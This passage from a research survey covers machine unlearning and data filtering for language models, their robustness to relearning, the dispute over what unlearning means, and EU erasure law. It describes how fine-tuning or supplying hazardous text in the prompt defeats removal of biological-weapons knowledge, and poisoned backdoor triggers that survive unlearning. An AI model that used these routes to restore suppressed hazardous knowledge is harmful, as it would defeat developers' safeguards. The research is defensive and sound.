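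Features separate concepts better than neurons do, but not completely. In Gemma, CRISP selected a feature automatically labeled as flowers that also responded to texts on how viruses copy themselves. Another, labeled as financial crises, also responded to texts on poisonings and terrorist attacks. Suppressing either feature could affect harmless text.

Embeddings have the same problem. After EMBER and SNMF had removed Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still say who Prince Harry is, even though the edit had changed the embedding of the token "Harry". Removing Valentine's Day from Llama did more damage. The model described the scent of a rose normally, but it explained "romance" as a style of music and got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. Words closely tied to the removed concept were affected most, including with methods that don't edit the embeddings.

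A concept with no distinct feature is harder to remove. PISCES did well on golf and baseball, for which the autoencoder had found distinct features, and worse on uranium, for which it had not. Removing concepts with more selected features also tended to damage the model's general knowledge more, probably because the small errors in each rebuilt vector add up. These patterns are tentative because they come from only 11 concepts. Results can also vary with the model. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no trace of a suppressed name in an 8-billion-parameter Llama but a clear trace in the 3-billion-parameter version.

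## Keeping a concept out during training, 2024 to 2026

In recovery tests, researchers keep retrieving knowledge that an edit was supposed to remove from a finished model. Some researchers therefore try to keep the knowledge out during training instead. If a developer removes all text about engineering viruses before training, the finished model has no leftover knowledge of the subject, so an attacker has to teach it from the beginning.

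A model trained on filtered data comes close to the standard that Triantafillou and colleagues proposed for concept removal, which is a model trained without any example of the concept. But the developer has to decide what to leave out, and pay to find it, before paying for the training run, whereas deletion starts from a finished model and a request. A developer who later wants to leave out another subject has to train again.

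### Filtering out documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched every training document for key terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents that the developers of WMDP had collected as hazardous biology. The program kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total. A small classifier then read the rest and rejected those that looked hazardous. The filtering used about 0.8 percent as much computation as training the model.

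For most of the training data, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the total. They preferred to remove too much rather than miss something.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. A model that had lost only the facts could still use this shortcut, so RMU's scores of around 30 percent probably reflect scrambled processing as well as missing knowledge. They therefore used two harder versions of the test. In one, the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The other leaves out questions that models could guess from the options alone. On that version, the filtered models scored lower than an unfiltered one but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning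 method that pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction. Filtering had no apparent effect on knowledge outside biology.

The filtered models also resisted relearning. The researchers trained them on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology over 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They reported that the models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defenses added afterward. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which teaches a model little about biological weapons, was a more informative test of leftover knowledge. It quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

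However, the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50 percent on the ordinary WMDP questions, barely more than a model would score by always picking the longest answer. They also point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. Collecting good hazardous text to train on may be harder.

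Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and easy with it. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, since they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, because it disrupts how the model processes such text. But no combination of defenses worked when an attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

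Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Two earlier groups filtered toxic text out of training data, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

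### Filtering out tokens

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page, but a model can learn from a few words on it. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from sentences quoted in the English web pages it trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filter individual tokens. In one version, the model still reads an unwanted token, but the training program ignores the loss on it, so the model never learns to predict it. In the other, the program also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

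Rathi and Radford automated the labeling because labeling every token by hand would take far too long. They used a sparse autoencoder for a 9-billion-parameter model to find 600 features that respond to medical text. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens with a weaker response, so that it could cover a phrase like "insert the catheter" instead of just its last word. They used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, which was practical to run on the whole training set.

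The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. When both methods reduced performance on medicine equally, filtering tokens harmed performance on biology less than filtering documents did. At the largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with medical tokens replaced. Compared with a model trained on filtered documents, it needed about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size.

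In the relearning test, an attacker needed 13 times as much text after token replacement as after RMU to bring a 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much as after RMU, a far smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiments differ in subject, model size and the defenses they compare. They also measure different things, since a model can get better at predicting medical prose without being able to answer difficult questions. With every method, larger models needed less relearning relative to their original training.

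Rathi and Radford tested whether a model needs to know a subject to recognize and refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The token-filtered model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so this kind of refusal may not work if different removed subjects need different treatment.

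Rathi and Radford say that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety. By August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the published results apply to commercial models.

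### Confining a concept to removable parameters

Hazardous text that a filter misses stays in the training data, and a filter that catches nearly all of it also discards a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has 44 percent precision at 98 percent recall. For every 98 hazardous documents it catches, it misses two and discards about 125 harmless ones.

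*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) keeps the hazardous text in training but controls which parameters learn from it. The method adds extra neurons to a model before training. When the model trains on labeled text about the unwanted concept, the method weakens, blocks or reverses updates to the original neurons in chosen layers, so the extra neurons do most of the learning. After training, the owner deletes the extra neurons and briefly trains the rest of the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

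Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When they labeled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed more of the concept than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. When they labeled all of them, filtering held up best under retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text it was applied to.

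Cloud and colleagues' method probably works with incomplete labels because of an effect they call *absorption*. The extra neurons learn to predict forest words from the labeled stories. Because these neurons are active on every story, they also help predict forest words in the unlabeled ones. This lowers the loss on those words, so the original neurons have little left to learn from them. In another experiment, the researchers confined learning about the token "California" to one number in the activations. That number also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not labeled.

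A test on a 700-million-parameter model gave less clear-cut results. The researchers routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons at first raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, which was meant to be unaffected. After a short period of training on web text to repair the damage, and retraining on two hazardous documents, the increases were 0.18 on hazardous biology and 0.03 on web text. The removal was by then selective, but most of its original effect was gone.

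Shilov and colleagues improved the method and called it selective gradient masking. Let r stand for the removable parameters and k for the ones to keep. On text labeled as the unwanted concept, the model uses all its parameters to make predictions, but the program updates only r:

r ← r − η · ∂L/∂r,  k stays the same

On text labeled as harmless, the program sets r to zero while the model makes its predictions, so that k learns to work without r. The program trains both parts as usual on text without a reliable label. After training, the owner sets r to zero permanently.

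Shilov and colleagues measured how much of the concept leaks into k by training a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled text had got through, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it in. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

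They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same loss on general subjects, masking left the model worse at biology than filtering did. In the relearning test, each model returned to the unfiltered model's loss on biology.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
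| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking slowed learning of general subjects by about 5 or 6 percent, which accounts for some of the masked model's resistance to relearning biology. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that was equally weak at general subjects, the two relearned biology at the same pace in the later stages. The models were too small for the WMDP benchmark to give meaningful results, so the experiment measured how well they predict biology articles, not whether they could help anyone do harm.

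Masking is more flexible than filtering because one training run produces a model with the concept and, after a few neurons are deleted, another without it. The developer still has to choose the concept before training starts. *FlexOlmo* similarly allows each data owner's contribution to be kept or removed, but uses a separate expert for each owner instead of a few neurons.

### Distilling a suppressed model

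In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues show that two models can behave almost identically while only one has hidden knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the models' predictions hardly differed. When they retrained the bilingual model on Korean, it recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new model with random starting parameters, trained to reproduce the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one.

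Eldan and Russinovich had hoped to make Llama 2 predict text like a model that had never been trained on Harry Potter. This experiment suggests that even if it had done so perfectly, its parameters could still have retained knowledge of the books.

Lee and colleagues first suppress a concept with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a fresh model on the resulting model's predictions, a process called distillation. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it doesn't acquire most of the knowledge still hidden in the old one. In their tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, distilled models relearned the suppressed skills far more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. In some cases, the distilled models were almost as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

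Starting from random parameters requires nearly as much work as a new training run, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. If w is a parameter of the suppressed model and N is random noise, the damaged parameter is

(1 − α) · w + α · β · N

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a parameter of 0.5 combined with noise of 0.3 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.218. A larger α destroys more of what the model stored, but the repair takes longer. At UNDO's strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, while filtering needs a label for every document.

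If that share held for a model like Grok 4, whose training cost an estimated $490 million, the procedure would cost roughly $290 million to $390 million. It makes more sense for a developer who already plans to distill a large model into a cheaper one, because unlearning is then the only extra step. Unlike filtering, it lets the developer choose which concept to remove after the first training run.

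The evidence for realistic models is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a milder version to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and slowed its relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material. But its general knowledge score fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resisting relearning and keeping general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to too little distillation, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

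### How much of a domain has to go

Filtering also raises the question of whether a developer needs to remove every document on a subject. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, treat the unwanted documents as samples from a distribution p₁ and the wanted ones as samples from p₂. The aim is an edited dataset whose distribution p satisfies

KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε

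The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how much worse p predicts data drawn from q than q itself does, and is zero when p and q are the same. The distribution of the edited data should therefore predict the unwanted documents badly and the wanted ones well.

For two bell curves of equal width, let K = KL(p₁‖p₂). The smallest possible harm to the wanted data is zero as long as α is at most K. Beyond that, it is

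ε = (√α − √K)²

Suppose the unwanted data has mean 0 and the wanted data has mean 2, both with variance 1, so K = 2. Removing all the unwanted data reaches α = 2 with ε = 0. Reaching α = 4.5 would require shifting the mean to 3, past the wanted data, which raises ε to 0.5.

Allouah and colleagues then ask which records to remove first. One of their methods starts with the unwanted records farthest from the average of the wanted ones, because these shift the dataset most. The table gives the share of unwanted records they had to delete to reach a set target. For the synthetic data, the target was to get halfway to full removal. For the rest, it was to halve a retrained model's success on the unwanted group. The last column uses the best of several selection rules.

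| Unwanted data | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, close to the wanted data | 65% | 18% |
| Synthetic, far from the wanted data | 65% | 50% |
| Comments containing profanity | 100% | 85% |
| Spam messages | 90% | 75% |
| Photographs of cats | 80% | 50% |

Halving a model's success on a subject does not remove the subject. A retrained classifier caught toxic comments among those with profanity almost as well as before until about 80 percent of them had been removed from its training data. Selective deletion also misses the unwanted documents that look most ordinary, which for hazardous knowledge might include a dull review article with one dangerous step in it.

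Two works from 2026 drop the reliance on bell curves or widen the theory. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, judge the edited data by how well a statistical test can distinguish it from the wanted and unwanted domains, and extend the analysis to domains made up of several parts. Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, train a classifier to tell unwanted from wanted text by its representations in a language model. With equal weight on both groups, the ideal classifier's score for a text x is

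log [p₁(x) / p₂(x)]

A text that is 20 times as likely in the unwanted domain scores log 20, or about 3. Mohanty and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of deletions, removing the texts with the highest true ratios is best for both aims. A real classifier only estimates these ratios. In tests on toxic comments and newsgroup posts, Mohanty and colleagues report that their method balanced the two aims better than earlier selection rules. The method only chooses what to delete, so the owner still has to retrain the model or apply an unlearning method.

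### Subjects with good and bad uses

None of these selection rules resolves the objection that filtering out a dual-use subject also removes its good uses. Cloud and colleagues add that a narrow filter may not work, because a model could learn enough from general biology to help build a weapon. A filter broad enough to prevent that might leave the model useless for biology.

The experiments show some of this damage. Removing only the biology articles from Wikipedia made Shilov and colleagues' model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and the stricter filter did more harm. In Rathi and Radford's tests, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions. Virology was one of the subjects that RMU damaged most, but O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their test of harmless biology because it overlaps with WMDP, so their results don't show how much ordinary virology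 the filtered models lost.

A developer could instead try to filter out harmful uses of a concept and keep harmless ones. That worked better than unlearning in Kale and Harris's experiments, but they had 2,583 matched pairs of harmful and harmless answers, which ordinary web text doesn't provide. GPT-5 wrote the harmless answers, and two people supervised the work.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that controls access to its model could filter the subject out of the training data and give trusted users a database of the missing material. The model could then use this material when it appears in the prompt. This same ability made the filtered models unsafe when anyone could supply the text.

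## The dispute over what unlearning should mean, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have used the word "unlearning" both for rerunning training without one record and for scrambling a model's activations whenever it processes text about viruses. Bogen and colleagues searched a preprint server for papers that mention unlearning or model forgetting. By early December 2024 they had found 428 from that year, more than from all earlier years combined. Several groups have argued that the shared name misleads people, but they disagree about which task should keep it. The ambiguity matters outside research too, because when a company tells a regulator it has "unlearned" someone's data, it is unclear what the company is promising.

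### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, divide the field into removal and suppression. They define removal as retraining the model without certain examples, or using a method with a comparable guarantee. They count nearly everything else as suppression, including methods that change a trained model's parameters to make certain outputs less likely. They argue that neither achieves what lawmakers hope for.

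Removing data doesn't control what a model produces. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, with no unlicensed copies of Disney's Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey because the data included personal photographs from places like Disney World. A user can also supply the missing information. If a developer removes one patient's records but keeps those of similar patients, someone who types in her address and a few personal details might still get a correct guess about her health. The *Deep Ignorance* models had a related weakness when the prompt supplied the missing biology.

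Suppression can leave the information in the model, and a filter may add more information to the system. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognize him, so the system as a whole still contains information about him. A filter also does nothing for someone who objects that a company trained on her data without consent.

Recovery tests have since supported the warning about suppression, but two categories are too few to describe some newer methods. RMU and distillation into a fresh model would presumably both count as suppression, yet a little retraining undoes most of RMU's effect, while some distilled models have withstood much more.

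Bogen and colleagues also warn courts against treating a retrained model as proof in copyright cases. If an artist sues over a generated picture, the company could retrain without her work and show that the new model still draws something similar. That wouldn't prove that her work played no part in the original picture, because copies and imitations of it may remain in the data. If the new model draws something different, removing her work may not be the reason, since even two models trained on identical data can draw different pictures. The researchers advise judges and regulators to ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, and to abandon the idea of a model that can do "everything but X".

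### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish training, which lowers a model's error on a finite set of examples, from learning, which lowers it on the whole distribution that the examples came from. They therefore call removing particular examples *untraining*, and reserve *unlearning* for removing everything that expresses a concept or behavior.

Let S be the forget set, and let S_full be all the examples in the training data D that express the concept, so that S is part of S_full. If D \ S means D without S, the two aims are

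untraining: Delete(Train(D), S, D) ≈ Train(D \ S)

unlearning: Delete(Train(D), S, D) ≈ Train(D \ S_full)

The sign ≈ means that the two distributions of models are hard to tell apart. Triantafillou and colleagues deliberately do not specify how to measure this. Both procedures receive the same inputs and differ only in the model they have to match.

Suppose an image model has trained on many circles and few stars, and S contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognizes circles, because it also learned them from the circles outside S, but it may get the star wrong. After unlearning, it should do no better on either shape than a model that never saw that shape.

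The two aims coincide if S contains every example of the concept. They differ most when S contains only ordinary examples that the model hardly depended on. A model trained with differential privacy, for instance, hardly has to change to untrain a single example, but it could have to change a lot to unlearn the concept behind that example.

Triantafillou and colleagues briefly acknowledge that a few examples don't determine a concept, but this limits the definition more than they suggest. Suppose S consists of three passages from a Harry Potter novel. The concept could be the series or fantasy fiction in general, and each has its own S_full and reference model. A procedure that receives only the model, the training data and the three passages does the same thing whichever concept the owner has in mind, so it can't match both reference models. The owner also has to provide more information,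 such as a name for the concept or examples of what to keep. CRISP, for example, compares texts on virology with texts on general biology.

Triantafillou and colleagues exclude abilities that have no natural S_full from their definition. For example, an image model can learn to detect edges from almost any picture, so there is no sensible subset to leave out. They also note that forget sets for large language models may not come from the training data, and that the definition would have to be broader to cover such cases.

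The distinction helps explain why a method can pass one test and fail another. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples in a dataset. Methods designed for untraining failed badly in these experiments, because removing the corruption required generalizing to examples nobody had found.

It also affects the choice of test. A *membership inference attack* uses a model's behavior to estimate whether a given record was in its training data, so it is a natural test of untraining. But it shows little about whether the model has lost a dangerous ability, because the attack may find no trace of the forget set even though the model learned the same ability from other texts.

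### Keeping the word for a known forget set

Yoon and colleagues want the opposite usage, reserving "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, where the forget set is specified exactly and the result is judged against retraining. They argue that a forget set is a fact about the training data, whereas deciding what a concept includes is a matter of policy. A request to forget Stephen King, for example, could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of the films.

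They would describe other methods by what they do, so gradient ascent is output suppression and training a model to say "I don't know" is refusal. They class the Harry Potter experiment as knowledge editing because it replaced the model's answers with different ones, while Triantafillou and colleagues list it as untraining. Eldan and Russinovich set out to remove the books but also removed much of the wider subject, so the label depends on whether one goes by the aim or the effect.

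In Yoon and colleagues' main example, a developer trains a model without permission on mathematical solutions that another company's model wrote, and later has to make the model unlearn them. Several AI companies forbid the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. If the test only repeats the questions from the unauthorized data, the model can pass by refusing to answer them, even though the solutions may have made it better at mathematics in general.

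Suppose a model solves 60 percent of new problems, and a reference model trained without the solutions solves 40 percent. If the first model refuses the old questions but still solves 60 percent of the new ones, it keeps the full benefit of training on the solutions. Under this definition, its score must fall to about 40 percent, even if its owner would like to keep the skill. The score shouldn't fall further, because the model learned the rest from data the developer was allowed to use. Deleting a fixed list of examples can therefore reduce a general ability.

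Researchers have tested unlearning on poisoned data, where an attacker adds training examples that teach a model a hidden behavior, such as misclassifying any input that contains a certain trigger. A model retrained without the poisoned examples wouldn't have this behavior. In experiments that Yoon and colleagues cite, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove it, even though the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples. This suggests that the methods are weak at deletion itself, as well as at generalizing to examples outside the forget set.

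Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that a retrained model may not be what anyone wants, because it might still answer the forbidden question from other sources or make something up because it lacks the facts. They reply that both outcomes are compatible with successful deletion. Someone who wants the model to stay silent even when it could answer from permitted data is asking for a rule about outputs.

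The two proposals disagree more about names than substance. If someone can list S_full, it is an exactly specified forget set, and Yoon and colleagues' definition covers removing it. The dispute is over the usual case, where nobody can list it. Yoon and colleagues would accept qualifiers such as "data unlearning" if authors tied them to a guarantee and a reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues object that it is unclear whether "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" describe the method or the result, since deleting one example can change nothing or remove a whole concept.

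### What four benchmarks measure

Yoon and colleagues examined four common benchmarks to see which kind of forgetting each one tests. RWKU, the only one not described earlier, tests the removal of real-world knowledge.

| Benchmark | Retrained reference | Evidence of forgetting | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Yes | Answer probabilities similar to the reference's | Closeness to retraining |
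| MUSE | Yes | For privacy, membership inference compared with the reference; for memorized text and facts, low overlap with the true answers | Closeness to retraining in part, suppression in part |
| RWKU | No | Failure to answer, including under adversarial prompts | How well suppression holds up |
| WMDP | No | Low accuracy on hazardous subjects | Suppression of an ability |

The TOFU benchmark uses a retrained model as its reference, but Yoon and colleagues point to later papers that left that model out and counted any failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting. Under that scoring, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score.

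Lower scores aren't always better, because a retrained model can still give partly correct answers. In the rounding experiments on BBC articles, two of the unlearned models at first scored lower than the model retrained without the articles, even though they still held much of the knowledge, which rounding brought back.

WMDP's lack of a reference is a defect only if someone uses the benchmark to claim that knowledge has been deleted. Li and colleagues wanted to make models less useful to attackers. An absolute score is reasonable for that purpose, as long as other tests check whether the knowledge comes back.

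### What a developer may claim

The choice of definition determines which claims a developer can defend and what evidence they need. The table combines both groups' terms.

| Claim | Reference model | Suitable evidence | Triantafillou and colleagues' term | Yoon and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These records no longer influence the model | Trained without the records | Membership inference, and skills compared with the reference | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
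| The model lacks this concept | Trained without any example of it | Questions beyond the forget set, and recovery tests | Unlearning | Depends on the method, unless someone can list every example |
| The system won't reveal this | None | Attempts to get around the restriction | Neither | Suppression or refusal |

A developer who can't afford to retrain a large model can still make a limited claim about deletion. Yoon and colleagues suggest comparing the unlearned model with the best available substitute for a retrained one, and explaining how the substitute differs. If the unwanted data entered during fine-tuning, repeating only the fine-tuning without it may be enough. Otherwise the developer could repeat the comparison on a smaller model or use the last checkpoint from before the data was added. Yoon and colleagues also recommend measuring general performance against the same reference,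 because the unlearning method isn't at fault for a loss that retraining would also have caused.

### Erasure from models under European law

European regulators have so far focused mainly on what someone could extract from a model. The European Data Protection Board, which works to make national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, accepts in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, either directly or through queries, is insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

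The European Data Protection Board's approach is closer to testing whether information can be recovered from a model than to comparing the model with a retrained one. The Board wants authorities to consider attackers with direct access to the model, and notes that controls on outputs may not protect against them. It also warns that withstanding known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks.

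If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the authority can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate, and it may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. But if the company can show that it has since made the model anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's further use. Such a company would therefore have a strong reason to claim that unlearning had worked.

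The EDPB mentions unlearning only among extra safeguards that can help a company justify using personal data. For example, people could report that a model has memorized something about them, and the company could then evaluate unlearning techniques. The board also lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training, without ranking removal above suppression.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, makes more allowance for practical difficulties. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* describes erasure from a model as raising "particular and unprecedented difficulties" and allows companies to take disproportionate cost and complexity into account. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* includes an example in which people consent after learning that the company won't be able to erase data stored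 by the model.

According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, a company may retrain periodically to deal with many requests at once. If retraining would be disproportionate, it has to use robust filters or similar measures. CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained. It also recommends filters around a model to avoid processing personal data. These filters can't protect a model that anyone can download, because a user can run it without them.

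There is some precedent for accepting suppression. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results in the member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. Legal scholars still disagree about how far this reasoning applies to AI models. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), in *Forget Me Not?*, call unlearning a "vital new tool" and a "site of contestation", and propose combining it with other privacy protections.

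Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, summarize a July 2025 meeting of researchers and data protection regulators. The researchers disagreed about whether output filters count as unlearning, but agreed that developers didn't yet routinely use exact or approximate deletion and mostly relied on filters. They also doubted that companies would save up deletion requests for the next retraining, since a company may update an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. At least one researcher argued that regulators should care about what a model stores even if the model doesn't normally reveal it, because users can get around filters.
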